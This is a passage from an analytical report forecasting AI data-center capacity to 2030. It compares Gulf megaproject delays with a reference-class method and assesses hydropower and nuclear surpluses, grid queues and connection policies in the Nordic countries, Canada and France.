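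Flyvbjerg illustrates the method with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once helped write a school curriculum in Israel. Members of the team guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then tried to recall how long comparable teams had taken. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The expert had known about the other teams but had not used that knowledge in his first guess.

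Transport projects provide much of the statistical evidence. Flyvbjerg reports that rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more and roads 20.4% more, with no improvement over 70 years. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* reports that several governments, including those of the UK, Denmark and Switzerland, now use the method for their budgets.

These averages are for costs, so they don't directly measure delays. Construction overruns of this size would also add proportionally less to the total cost of a data center than to that of a railway. Buildings, land and utility works account for $12 billion of Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, so an overrun of 20 to 45% on them would add only 6 to 14% to the total.

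Flyvbjerg gives two reasons for bad forecasts. Planners may be sincerely too optimistic, or they may skew their forecasts to win approval and money. He expects the second mainly where political pressure is high. Both could apply in the Gulf. The UAE campus was part of a presidential visit, and Saudi Arabia's largest projects compete for money from the same sovereign wealth fund. An outsider usually can't tell which reason applies, but the outside view corrects for both because it starts from the results of past projects.

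### Ten Gulf projects

The table compares what developers and governments promised with what they delivered. Final costs are often unavailable, so most cost figures are early budgets.

| Project | Promise | Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barakah nuclear plant, UAE | 5.6 GW by 2020 | 5.6 GW in September 2024 | $20 billion bid, $24.4 billion by 2016 |
| Noor Abu Dhabi solar park | 1.2 GW in 2019 | 1.2 GW in 2019 | About $0.9 billion |
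| Al Dhafra solar park, Abu Dhabi | 2 GW in 2022 | 2 GW in 2023 | Unclear |
| Khazna data center, Ajman | 100 MW by late 2025 | 100 MW, nearly ready in December 2026 | Unclear |
| DataVolt data centers, Oxagon | At least 300 MW in 2028 | 100 MW now due in 2027 or 2028 | $5 billion agreement, $1 billion for the first 100 MW |
| Saudi renewable power | 27.3 GW by 2023 | About 2.8 GW at the end of 2023 | Unclear |
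| Masdar City, Abu Dhabi | A city of about 50,000 residents by 2016 | About 5% built by 2016 | $22 billion budget |
| King Abdullah Economic City, Saudi Arabia | 2 million residents by 2035 | Fewer than 10,000 in 2018 | About $27 billion budget at launch |
| The Line, Neom | A 170 km city, with a first phase by 2030 | Work halted until at least 2030 | Part of Neom's $500 billion |
| Neom Stadium | Ready for the 2034 World Cup | On hold | $2.5 billion budget |

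Barakah is a useful case because its four reactors were completed at different times. The UAE accepted a South Korean consortium's $20 billion bid to build all four by 2020, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the United Arab Emirates*. The first joined the grid in August 2020, and the others followed at intervals of 13 to 17 months. The fourth began commercial operation in September 2024, according to Dalton (2024), *UAE Hails ‘Historic Milestone’ As Fourth And Final Reactor Begins Commercial Operation*. Construction began in July 2012, so the plant took about 146 months instead of the planned 101, or 1.4 times as long. The $24.4 billion in the table includes items outside the construction contract, so comparing it with the $20 billion bid overstates the rise in cost.

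Most of the delay came after the first reactor looked almost finished. The World Nuclear Association's *Barakah Unit 1 construction completion a great achievement* (May 2017) described the work as over 95% complete and gave 2018 as the new starting date. The reactor didn't receive its operating licence until February 2020, and it joined the grid more than three years after the 2017 announcement. A data center needs no nuclear licence, but its finished buildings could similarly sit unused until permission is granted to import American chips.

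The two solar parks were quicker. Noor Abu Dhabi's developers signed their power contract in March 2017, and the park was running in 2019, as planned. Al Dhafra, a larger park contracted in 2020, opened in November 2023, about a year late. It took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as planned, depending on whether the deadline was the middle or the end of 2022.

Khazna's record is short and mixed. Its data center in Ajman, the closest precedent for the campus, is over a year late. But S&P Global (2025) says Khazna can build at scale and within a competitive time frame, and the first 200 MW of the campus supports that judgment.

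DataVolt may have cut its 2028 target for Oxagon from 300 MW to 100 MW, a reduction of two thirds, rather than from 1.5 GW. Data Center Dynamics' *DataVolt plans 1.5GW data center campus in Neom's Oxagon* (2025) gave 2028 as the date for only the first phase, of 300 MW. The table uses this smaller figure.

### Contracts do better than targets

The power plants came closer to their plans than the cities did. Barakah and the two solar parks reached full size on time or up to four years late. Masdar City, which Abu Dhabi planned as a carbon-neutral city, was due to be finished in 2016, but by then the completion date had moved to 2030. King Abdullah Economic City, on the Red Sea coast, had less than 1% of its planned population more than twelve years after its launch.

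The Line, a linear city planned to house as many people as New York, was to be the centrepiece of Neom. Lrytas' *Ambicingiausias pasaulio miesto projektas pakibo ant plauko* (June 2026) reported that work on it would stop for at least four years. Gulf Times' *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* (2026) cited sources who expected Saudi Arabia to scrap Neom's World Cup stadium.

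A power plant is easier to finish on schedule than a new city. A contract sets its size and completion date, and a state buyer has agreed to pay for its output over decades. The contractors have usually built similar plants before. The owner earns little until the plant runs, so it has a strong reason to finish. A new city also needs thousands of families and employers to move there, which no contract can guarantee.

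However, the type of project can't be the whole explanation. Saudi Arabia's renewable targets were for ordinary solar and wind farms, which developers in the region know well, and the country still missed them. In 2016 the government set a target of 9.5 GW by 2023, and in 2019 it raised this to 27.3 GW. At the end of 2023 the country had about 2.8 GW, or 30% of the original target and 10% of the raised one. Most of the targeted capacity had no developer under contract when the government set the target.

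A signed contract with a buyer therefore looks like a better predictor than whether the project is a power plant or a city. The comparison exaggerates the contract's effect, because developers and banks sign contracts mainly for projects that already look likely to succeed. Announcements come much earlier, when many projects still have serious problems to solve. The stage a project has reached is still useful for forecasting, but signing a contract for a doubtful project would not make it as reliable as Barakah.

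The sample is also far too small for precise odds. Only three of the projects with contracts are finished, and all three are power plants in one emirate. Flyvbjerg's first step requires a class of projects large enough for statistics, and there aren't enough large Gulf data centers to form one. A ratio of 1.4 is in the middle of the range for the late projects, but another forecaster could reasonably choose 1.2 or 1.6.

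### Which group the AI campus belongs to

The first 200 MW of the UAE campus was a contracted project, like the power plants. The other 800 MW of Stargate UAE has partners but no confirmed construction work, so it resembles a power plant shortly before its owners sign the main contracts. The remaining 4 GW is only planned, which makes it closer to the Saudi renewable targets.

The forecast depends heavily on which group of past projects is used for comparison. If the full campus were as complete by its deadline as Masdar City was by its original one, it would reach 5% of its planned size, or 250 MW, only 50 MW more than the two finished buildings. If it matched Saudi Arabia's progress toward its higher renewable target, it would reach about 500 MW. If it followed Barakah, all 5 GW would eventually run, but several years late.

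None of these comparisons fits the campus well. Unlike a city, it needs only a few customers, and one large AI developer could fill a gigawatt. But this also makes it dependent on a few decisions, a risk that a power plant with a 24-year state contract doesn't face. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that plans can change even after construction has started, as when OpenAI withdrew from an expansion of the Abilene campus.

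A campus is also easier to stop halfway than a nuclear plant, because a data center with two of its ten buildings can serve customers for years, while a half-built reactor produces no power. Owners therefore have less reason to continue if demand weakens or chips become hard to get. For the UAE campus, the main danger is probably that G42 stops at a smaller size, and long delays are a lesser risk.

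One of Saudi Arabia's failed city projects may become an AI data center. Gerke (2026), in *The Line*, reported in August that this was now the plan. Neom already has land and some infrastructure there, which could help. But a new purpose doesn't by itself bring contracts or customers, and investors have good reason to be wary of Neom's timetables.

### The UAE campus at the end of 2030

From the unveiling of the campus to Nagraj's report that the first two buildings were complete, the first 200 MW took about 19 months, or 10.5 MW a month. About 49 months then remained until the end of 2030, so a simple projection is:

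capacity at the end of 2030 = 200 MW + 49 × megawatts added per month

At 10.5 MW a month, the campus would reach about 0.7 GW. If G42 opened capacity only in blocks of 200 MW, one every 19 months, the third block would be ready in early 2030, for a total of 0.6 GW. If site preparation started in late 2024, as a remark by Khazna's chief executive suggests, the first 200 MW would have taken about 26 months, and the result would be similar.

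This slow case assumes that Khazna builds one block at a time for four years. That would be strange for a company with an experienced workforce and a finished design, and Khazna's plan for the full gigawatt implies much more work in parallel.

A faster case starts from that plan and applies the delay typical of the late power plants, a factor of 1.4. Khazna's 36 months for the full gigawatt would become 50, moving completion from October 2028 to December 2029. Khazna would add the last 800 MW over 36 months, or 22 MW a month. If it kept up that pace for another year, the campus would reach 1.3 GW by the end of 2030.

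The second faster case uses the pace of leading American campuses. Each campus's pace is its latest capacity figure from Epoch AI divided by the time it took to reach that capacity after land clearing began. Clearing began in February 2024 at New Carlisle, May 2024 at Stargate Abilene and February 2025 at Colossus 2.

| Pace | Capacity | Time | MW per month | UAE campus at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
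| First UAE block | 200 MW | 19 months | 10.5 | 0.7 GW |
| Khazna's plan, with a 40% delay | 800 MW | 36 months | 22 | 1.3 GW |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 29 months | 28 | 1.6 GW |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 32 months | 32 | 1.8 GW |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 21 months | 59 | 3.1 GW |

All five rows assume that work on the next buildings starts by December 2026 and continues without a break, and that the campus gets enough electricity, chips, money and tenants. They also assume that "200 MW" means IT load. If it means facility power, the first row falls to about 0.6 GW and the second to about 1 GW.

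The comparison with American campuses makes the UAE look slightly faster than it is. Epoch AI generally allows 150 days after the roof is complete to fit out the building and install racks and networks, or longer if cooling or power equipment is missing. The American dates are therefore estimates of when capacity started working, while the UAE date is for finished buildings. If the UAE's first 200 MW isn't running until spring 2027, its pace is closer to 9 MW a month.

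Colossus 2 is the least realistic model. No developer has kept up its pace at one site for four years. SpaceXAI started with an existing building and brought in temporary gas turbines, neither of which would help much with an expansion of several gigawatts in the desert. At the UAE's average efficiency, 3.1 GW of IT load would need about 3.9 GW of electricity, well beyond what Abu Dhabi's known new plants could spare for the campus.

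The slow and middle cases could, however, be too pessimistic if construction of the next buildings is already well advanced. Epoch AI's median date for the full gigawatt, January 2028, would require another 800 MW in about 13 months. That is slightly faster than Colossus 2's average pace, and plausible only if Khazna started most of the eight buildings long before December 2026. A new satellite image could show how far along they are, which would be better evidence than any of the historical comparisons.

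Khazna would have to add 47 MW a month, 4.5 times its pace so far, to match the 2.5 GW likely at the largest American site. Abilene and New Carlisle both averaged less than that. The UAE campus is therefore unlikely to match the largest American one by the end of 2030, even if its builders work as fast as most of their leading American competitors.

The war with Iran could make all of these projections wrong. Barakah and both solar parks reached full size before Iran attacked the UAE in 2026, so their delays don't include time for redesigning a project to withstand missiles. The Straits Times reported that Reuters could not establish how the planned changes would affect costs or dates. Flyvbjerg concedes that an outside view, the method used here, may miss outcomes with no precedent. If the UAE moves later buildings to other sites, national capacity could still follow the middle case while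 the original site stays at 1 GW or less.

### The same calculation for Saudi Arabia

There is less evidence from Saudi Arabia, where Humain and its partners have not yet finished a comparable campus. In September 2026, DataVolt promised to complete its first 100 MW at Oxagon within 13 months. Its chief executive, Rajit Nanda, told Martin that this would be the fastest construction of such a facility in the world. It would be faster than the first building at Abilene, which Epoch AI estimates took 16 months to provide 103 MW, but DataVolt had already broken ground when it made the promise. The first phase of Colossus 2 was faster still, but it used an existing building.

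If DataVolt met its deadline and kept adding 100 MW every 13 months, Oxagon would have about 400 MW by the end of 2030. With a 40% delay, it would have just under 300 MW. Oxagon could therefore plausibly reach the current phase's 360 MW by then, but not the full 1.5 GW unless DataVolt builds several blocks at once.

Humain's 6 GW campus at Al-Saad has more room to grow, but no data halls are known to be under construction. If work on them started in January 2027, the campus would reach about 0.5 GW by the end of 2030 at the UAE's pace and 1.4 GW at Abilene's. Even at Colossus 2's pace, it would reach only 2.8 GW, less than half its planned size. At Abilene's pace, each six months of delay would cut the 2030 total by 170 MW.

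## Hydropower regions in the Nordic countries and Canada

Northern Scandinavia and parts of Canada already have large dams and few people living near them, so they seem able to power a campus of several gigawatts sooner than Abu Dhabi, which would have to build new power stations. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* lists "abundant hydropower, low-cost energy, cool climate" among the reasons for choosing the Arctic port of Narvik. American chip rules are also less strict for the Nordic countries and Canada than for the Gulf.

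Even so, none of these regions is likely to power a single campus larger than about 0.8 GW by 2030. Other customers already count on much of the surplus, new lines take years to build, and several governments now decide which large users may have the remaining power.

### What a reservoir offers

In a hydropower plant, one cubic metre of water that drops 400 metres yields about 1 kilowatt-hour, so a plant with that drop would use about 25 million cubic metres a day to supply a constant gigawatt. A reservoir stores the water until the operator needs it, so the plant can run at night and in calm weather, and it can change its output within minutes.

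Norway's reservoirs store far more energy than any battery. When full, they hold about 87 TWh, which is more than half the electricity the country uses in a year and over 4,000 times the capacity of the batteries at Masdar's round-the-clock solar plant.

Hydropower costs little to produce because the water is free and many of the dams were paid off long ago. That doesn't guarantee a low price, because the owner can export the power instead. Prices are lowest where the export lines are too small to carry the whole surplus, as in northern Norway and northern Sweden.

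Cool air also reduces the power a campus needs. At AWS's average efficiency in Stockholm, a campus would need only about 2.7 GW of facility power to match the largest American site likely to exist by 2030.

### How much of a surplus one campus would take

Sweden has four electricity price areas. The northernmost, SE1, covers the region around Luleå and has few inhabitants, big rivers and a growing number of wind farms. The table gives round figures in terawatt-hours, close to those of recent years. The dry-year figures are based on a fifth less hydropower.

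| SE1, northern Sweden | Normal year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Hydropower | 20 | 16 |
| Wind and other sources | 7 | 7 |
| Local use | 11 | 11 |
| Surplus | 16 | 12 |
| 1 GW of constant load | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Share of the surplus | 55% | 73% |

SE1's surplus could in principle supply one 1 GW campus, but not two. Stegra, which is building a hydrogen-based steel plant in Boden, near Luleå, has ordered more than 700 MW of electrolysers, which split water to make the hydrogen. They would use about 6 TWh a year if they ran constantly. Together, the steel plant and the campus would use nearly all of the surplus in a normal year and need more than that in a dry one.

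A region with a yearly surplus of electricity can also run short at the winter peak. Quebec exports electricity in most years, but most of its homes have electric heating, and demand reached a record of about 43 GW on a very cold day in February 2023. On such a day, every turbine may already be running even though the reservoirs hold plenty of water, so meeting a higher peak would require more turbines, imports or customers who agree to switch off.

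A campus could agree to have its power cut at times, as Quebec's cryptocurrency miners do for up to 300 hours a year, or 3.4% of the time. A training run could save its progress and pause for those hours, although tens of billions of dollars of equipment would sit idle. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) lists such non-firm connections among the policies that can get data centers onto the grid faster. These connections are of little use in a long drought, when cuts might last for weeks.

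Much of northern Sweden's hydropower goes to cities in the south over transmission lines that are often full. A campus near the dams avoids that bottleneck, but it still needs a strong local substation, a large flat site, fibre and construction workers. Few places near the dams have all of these, and heavy industry wants those places too.

### Northern Norway and the Narvik campus

The largest AI project in northern Norway is at Kvandal, near Narvik. OpenAI announced it in 2025 as Stargate Norway, together with Nscale and Aker, a Norwegian investment company. They planned a 230 MW site, which they hoped to expand by 290 MW, and aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia GPUs there by the end of 2026.

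OpenAI had planned to take about half of the site as the first customer, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*, but it never signed an agreement. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent that capacity instead. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that this added to Microsoft's earlier $6.2 billion commitment at the same campus.

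The new agreement covers more than 30,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, which Nscale is due to deliver in 2027 (Nscale, 2026). At 3.6 kW each, they would draw about 108 MW, or 118 MW with cooling and losses at the Stockholm rate. That is almost exactly half of 230 MW, so Microsoft has probably taken over all of OpenAI's intended share and may now have most of the campus.

Microsoft is the tenant of the Narvik data center, but OpenAI has not left entirely and may become one of the users. OpenAI told ITPro, in *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, that it would get computing in Norway through Microsoft, as it does elsewhere. This may be why Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, still described OpenAI as the customer in September.

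Nobody appears to be using the campus yet. Fenstad reports that the contractor Hent has contracts for three buildings totaling 100 MW and expects to finish them in 2027. *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026) also lists the first building as due that year. The campus will therefore miss its original target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026.

Nscale also wants to build a larger campus, of up to 1 GW, at Hemnes, in the Helgeland district further south. It has applied to Statnett, the national grid operator, for the power, but Valle writes that the queue is packed and that others would have to drop out before Nscale could get it.

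Nscale has hydropower sites of its own, but its largest reported deal is for a campus in the United States. Digi.no, citing *Bloomberg*, reports that Anthropic will pay $45 billion over six years for about 460 MW, twice the size of Narvik, at a site in West Virginia. Anthropic may have had its own reasons for preferring the United States, but the choice suggests that Nscale could not offer as much power in Norway as quickly.

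Norwegian politics could lengthen the wait. On 2 November 2026 the Socialist Left Party proposed temporarily stopping construction of new data centers, modelled on a five-year restriction on shopping centers from 1999. Tekna, an association of technology and science professionals, wants Statnett to stop reserving power for data centers until the government presents its policy, expected in late 2027. Norway has adopted neither proposal (Pedersen, 2026, *Nordic countries are rethinking how data centres get power*).

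Pedersen also cites Statnett figures showing that the queued data centers would use the equivalent of 60% of Norway's electricity surplus if developers built them all. Norway's net exports have typically been 12 to 20 TWh a year, so 60% would be 7 to 12 TWh, or about 0.8 to 1.4 GW of constant load. Together, the queued projects would use less than the 2.7 GW that a single campus would need to match the largest American site.

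### Northern Sweden

The best-known data center in northern Sweden is Meta's campus in Luleå, which opened in 2013. Early plans put its full demand at around 120 MW. Only Meta uses the site, to run its own services, so it is an example of what the region can supply but is not known to host very large training runs. It is unclear whether any bigger AI campus in the region has both a grid agreement and a signed tenant.

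A developer could still build quickly in northern Sweden if it took over the site and grid connection of a failed industrial project. The battery maker Northvolt went bankrupt in March 2025, leaving a very large, partly equipped factory in Skellefteå. A developer that took over such a site would start with land, roads and a strong substation, much as SpaceXAI started Colossus 2 with an existing building. Otherwise, a new campus has to compete for grid capacity with steel plants and mines that applied earlier.

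### Iceland

Iceland produces about 20 TWh of electricity a year, roughly 70% from hydropower and the rest from geothermal plants. A campus drawing a constant gigawatt would use 44% of that, and aluminium smelters already use most of the country's electricity under long-term contracts. Iceland has no power cable to another country, so it can't import electricity in a dry year. In the winter of 2021–22, when reservoirs were low, the national power company, Landsvirkjun, cut deliveries to smelters and data centers and turned away new cryptocurrency miners.

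Iceland's AI sites are small. One of the largest, a campus near Keflavik owned by the Nordic company atNorth, has room for about 80 MW. Its main AI tenant is Crusoe, the American company that developed the Abilene campus for OpenAI. Crusoe announced in 2025 that it would expand there from 33 to 57 MW.

Landsvirkjun's next two projects, the Hvammur hydropower plant and a wind farm near Búrfell, would add about 215 MW of capacity but generate only about 130 MW on average. Even a campus that received all of this power, which is unlikely, would be a tenth of the size of Colossus 2.

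### Finland

Finland gets most of its power from nuclear plants and wind farms and less than a fifth from hydropower, but it has the Nordic region's strongest candidate for a large campus. InternetUA (2026), summarising reports by the Finnish broadcaster Yle, says earthworks are under way in Forssa for what would be Finland's largest data center, which could use about 8% of the country's electricity at full size. Finland uses about 85 TWh a year, so 8% is close to 7 TWh, or an average of nearly 0.8 GW.

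Forssa's city manager, Jari Kesäniemi, said that the grid operator, Fingrid, had assured the city there would be enough power. This is better evidence than a place in the grid queue, but weaker than energised capacity. It is unclear who the tenant will be. If the developer added capacity at the pace of the first UAE block, 10.5 MW a month, starting in September 2026, Forssa would have about 550 MW by the end of 2030.

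Nebius's data center in Mäntsälä is one of the largest sites where AI chips already run, and Nebius has been expanding it to 75 MW. Several customers will probably share the capacity, as at Neom.

Finland's total data center electricity use could grow fast without producing one giant campus. *Syövätkö datakeskukset sähkön Suomesta?* (Kallio, 2026) reports that about 20 large data centers were under construction in June 2026. If developers complete every known project with a building permit, the country's data centers will use 13 to 23 TWh a year by the end of 2030, or 12 to 19% of national consumption, according to a study by the research centre VTT cited in Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026). That is an average of 1.5 to 2.6 GW spread over many sites, so all of Finland's data centers together would use about as much as one American campus.

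### The queues in Finland and Denmark

The IEA found in November 2026 that planned projects far exceed grid capacity in Denmark and Finland, as well as in Texas and Northern Virginia. Even if developers drop many of these projects, their requests for grid connections can delay a campus that needs power by 2030.

Data centers grow much faster than grids. Data-center capacity grew tenfold in two years, according to IEA satellite monitoring reported in 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026). Denmark's state grid company, Energinet, warned in May 2026 that very large connections could take five to ten years.

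Denmark relies on wind rather than hydropower, but it shows how quickly a Nordic country can close its doors. Energinet stopped connecting new projects in March. A law in force since 12 October lets it move large data centers to the back of the queue, as ServerNews (2026) reported. The law sorts applicants into four categories:

1. households, small companies and critical public services
2. heavy transport, heating, industry and biogas
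3. batteries and other energy storage
4. large consumers such as data centers

On 30 November Energinet announced that it had no room for new projects in the last two categories. Its acting chief executive, Søren Dupont Kristensen, could not offer any concrete short-term solution, according to B.T.'s *Nye datacentre kan ikke få adgang til det pressede danske elnet* (2026). Denmark is therefore not an option for 2030 unless a developer already has a connection agreement.

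Finland is also considering restrictions. *Datakeskuksia yritetään suitsia uusin keinoin, jottei sähkön hinta pomppaisi* (Rämö, 2026) links the planned laws to fears of higher electricity prices. Computer Weekly's *Nordic datacentre investments surge amid tightening licence rules* (June 2026) found that grid strain is pushing governments across the region toward tougher regulation.

### Objections and replies

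Residents in Finland worry that data centers will cause electricity shortages or raise prices. Fingrid expects national consumption to rise by almost 40% within five years if all planned projects, including electric boilers, go ahead. Its head of grid planning, Jussi Jyrinsalo, accepts that prices could rise if developers build a large share of the planned data centers. Antti Paananen of the Finnish Energy Authority says it is hard to tie the market price to any one consumer. They can both be right, because one data center in Lahti has a small effect on the national market, even if it doubles the city's consumption, but 20 of them have a large effect.

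Municipal leaders mostly say that the power market is not their job. Riikka Moilanen, the head of Janakkala municipality, said the municipality assesses permits and environmental effects, while other bodies decide whether there is enough electricity. She expects a proposed data center to bring construction jobs, land rent and perhaps €500,000 a year in property tax. This arrangement helps developers because the authority that grants the building permit collects the income, while electricity customers across the country share any increase in prices.

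The permitted projects would create permanent jobs, but few relative to the construction spending. VTT estimates €16.5 to 32 billion of construction, excluding servers, and 3,500 to 6,000 permanent jobs in 2030, or around €5 million per job. The Finnish data-center industry association published the study, so the estimates are unlikely to understate the benefits.

The bank OP Pohjola surveyed 141 senior executives at large companies in Finland, Pedersen reports, and 84% expected more competition for electricity. More than 80% still wanted energy policy to treat data centers and traditional industry equally, but they split almost evenly on whether public support for foreign-owned projects should end. Samuli Honkapuro, a professor of energy markets at LUT University, thinks Finland can meet the extra demand without fossil fuels if data centers can cut back when power is scarce and move work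 to other countries. An operator could move inference this way, but could not easily move a training run, which would have to pause.

In Narvik some of the distrust came from secrecy. According to Klassekampen's *Tek-herrenes norske eventyr* (2025), the municipality called councillors to an extraordinary meeting about an unnamed industrial project, and they had to sign a confidentiality agreement and hand back the papers afterwards. The companies point to local benefits. Hent's parent company promises jobs, training and orders for suppliers in the region. Nscale has formed a joint venture with the regional energy group Nordkraft to run the facilities (Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*) and wants to cool the site with seawater to reduce its electricity use (Seglsten, 2026, *Nscale vil kjøle ned datasenteret i Narvik med sjøvann*).

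Sámi reindeer herders object that, although a data center covers little ground, the power lines and wind farms that supply it can cut across a whole grazing district. Reindeer move long distances between seasonal pastures and tend to avoid power lines, roads and wind turbines. In 2021 Norway's Supreme Court ruled that the licences for two wind farms at Fosen, in central Norway, violated the herders' right to their culture. The turbines kept running, and the owners later reached settlements that included compensation and additional winter pasture. The ruling makes new wind farms and lines slower and riskier to plan, and northern Norway would need both to supply more than one or two large campuses.

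### Quebec

Canada's hydropower provinces have gone further than Norway or Finland in choosing who gets electricity. Quebec's public utility, Hydro-Québec, once had to serve any customer that asked for less than 50 MW. Since 2023, any new project of 5 MW or more has needed approval from the energy minister, who considers the project's economic and environmental benefits and the grid's capacity.

In the first round, in November 2023, the government chose 11 projects totaling 956 MW, mostly for batteries and cleaner industry. A single gigawatt campus would have needed more power than the entire round allocated. Smaller data centers have fared better. QScale designed its campus in Lévis, across the river from Quebec City, for 142 MW shared among several customers.

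Quebec's power surplus has also shrunk. Low rainfall cut Hydro-Québec's exports by about a third in 2023. The utility's plan for 2035 calls for 8 to 9 GW of new capacity from wind farms, better turbines in existing dams and some new hydropower. But the province wants much of this to replace oil and gas in heating, transport and factories. New large dams would be finished too late for a campus opening in 2030.

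### British Columbia

British Columbia recently finished Site C, a large dam on the Peace River that took ten years to build and cost about C$16 billion. It can generate up to 1,100 MW at a time but only about 5.1 TWh a year, an average of about 580 MW. A campus drawing a constant gigawatt would use about 1.7 times the dam's yearly output.

The province also needs that power for other customers, including mines and gas-export terminals. In a recent drought it had to import about a fifth of its electricity. In late 2025 the government therefore announced a competition for data centers, offering 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for other data centers over the first two years. BloombergNEF describes such competitive processes as a way to give scarce capacity to strategically important projects. A single bidder that won the full 300 MW would have less than a quarter of the power needed for Colossus 2's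 current IT load.

The telecoms company Bell Canada has planned around such limits. Its AI network in British Columbia is to spread 500 MW over six sites, starting with 7 MW in Kamloops. That layout suits inference but would not support one very large training run.

### Manitoba and Labrador

Manitoba's winter peak demand is about 5 GW, so a one-gigawatt campus would raise it by about a fifth. In 2022 the province paused new connections for cryptocurrency mines after 17 applicants asked for 371 MW, more than half the capacity of its newest dam, the 695 MW Keeyask plant. Manitoba Hydro expects to run short of capacity around 2030 and plans to build gas turbines to cover its existing customers' winter peaks, so it has little hydropower to offer a campus.

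Labrador has very little power to sell, even though its Churchill Falls plant can produce 5,428 MW. A 1969 contract commits most of that power to Quebec until 2041, and mines and towns in Labrador use much of the rest. Under a preliminary agreement from December 2024, Quebec and Newfoundland and Labrador would add about 3.9 GW, including 2,250 MW from a new dam at Gull Island. The new plants would start in the mid-2030s at the earliest. Newfoundland and Labrador's new government, elected in October 2025, ordered an independent review of the agreement.

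### The largest site each region could power by 2030

The estimates below are for facility power at one site at the end of 2030. They are judgments based on projects under way, the size of past allocations and how long new connections take.

| Region | Plausible largest site | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Norway | 230 to 520 MW | Whether Narvik gets its planned expansion |
| Northern Sweden | 200 to 500 MW | An existing industrial connection becoming free |
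| Finland | 500 to 800 MW | Forssa getting its full connection and a tenant |
| Iceland | 80 to 150 MW | New plants and contracts with the smelters |
| Quebec | 150 to 500 MW | The energy minister's choice |
| British Columbia | 100 to 300 MW | One bidder winning most of the AI allocation |
| Manitoba | 50 to 200 MW | Spare winter capacity |
| Labrador | Under 100 MW | Power not already sold to Quebec |

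Quebec has the widest gap between the power it could give an AI campus and the power it probably will. Its grid is larger than the UAE's, and one minister can decide who gets the power, so the province could reserve a gigawatt for a campus, as Abu Dhabi has. So far it has preferred to spread power among many employers. Governments in Norway, Denmark and British Columbia face the same pressure from voters and industry, so it is hard to imagine any of them allocating several gigawatts to a single AI company before 2030.

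## France, China and other places with electricity to spare

France exports more electricity than any other country in Europe, and its government is inviting AI companies to use the surplus, unlike the governments of Norway and Quebec. China adds generating capacity faster than any other country, but its AI developers can't get enough advanced chips. India has plans for several gigawatt-scale campuses. Paraguay, Ethiopia and Bhutan have sold spare hydropower to neighbours and Bitcoin miners. Of these countries, only China could clearly power a campus with 2.5 GW of IT load, the likely size of the largest American site, by the end of 2030.

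### France's nuclear surplus

France generated 547.5 TWh of electricity in 2025 and exported a record net 92.3 TWh, according to the *2025 Annual Electricity Review* from RTE, the country's high-voltage grid operator. The exports averaged 10.5 GW, enough for two 5 GW campuses at full load. Most of France's electricity comes from 57 nuclear reactors, which cost little more to run at full output than at half. Consumption is nearly 6% lower than before the energy crisis, so the reactors produce a surplus almost all year.

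The exports earned €5.4 billion, or about €58 per megawatt-hour. At that price, a campus drawing a constant gigawatt would pay about €510 million a year, a small sum next to the cost of its chips. But the surplus is not guaranteed. In 2022, corrosion problems shut down many reactors, and France imported more electricity than it exported. The surplus also shrinks on cold winter evenings, because many French homes have electric heating.

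More than 200 other projects, with a combined demand of nearly 33 GW, are waiting for grid connections, according to Review Energy's *France to invest €8 billion by 2030 to accelerate grid connections*. If half of them went ahead and ran at full load, they would use about 145 TWh a year, well over the current surplus. Actual use could be much lower. RTE told the news service Montel that data centers connected in the past two to three years use only about 20% of the capacity they requested, according to Compare the Cloud's *French NGOs move to block €30bn data centre*.

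Reserved grid connections can keep others off the grid even when they go unused. The Shift Project, a French think tank, warns in LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France* (2026) that data centers are competing for connections with factories that want to stop burning fossil fuels. The French AI developer Mistral wants the government to reserve nuclear power for European companies (Stan, *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it*, 2026).

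### The fast-track sites

An ordinary grid connection can take up to nine years in the most crowded parts of the Paris region, longer than getting permits and building the data center (Loupia, 2026, *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center*). The state therefore created a fast track for very large users, which the energy regulator, CRE, approved in May 2025. Under the procedure, described in CRE's *La Commission de régulation de l’énergie approuve la procédure de raccordement* (2025), the state first chooses sites that suit a large load on the 400-kilovolt network, France's highest voltage. A developer must then show that its project is realistic and pay the extra cost of a quick connection.

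A fast-track grid connection in France takes about three years, according to *Enseignements du BP2025 sur le SDDR* (2026), from the national commission for public debate (CNDP). This could save up to six years in the Paris region. The procedure originally covered loads of 400 MW to 1 GW, but Review Energy reports that the grid operator RTE is planning a round for five data centers of 700 to 2,000 MW each, with connections in 2028 and 2029.

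### The Emirati-backed campus near Paris

The first fast-track customer was Campus AI, at Fouju, a village southeast of Paris. It is a joint venture of the Emirati investment fund MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia, announced in May 2025 (École polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025)). Mubadala and G42, the company building the UAE campus, founded MGX.

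Under the grid contract of January 2026, RTE will supply 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029 (RTE, 2026). RTE is designing the connection for up to 1,400 MW but gives no date for the last stage. The construction group Eiffage reports in *Campus AI* (2026) that it has a contract worth more than €120 million for the 1,400 MW substation and shared infrastructure. The local authority, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, lists the other steps in its *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026).

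| Date | Step | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Joint venture | Announced |
| January 2026 | Fast-track grid contract | Signed |
| June 2026 | Substation contract and first customer, Mistral | Announced |
| July and August 2026 | Environmental and building permits for phase one | Granted |
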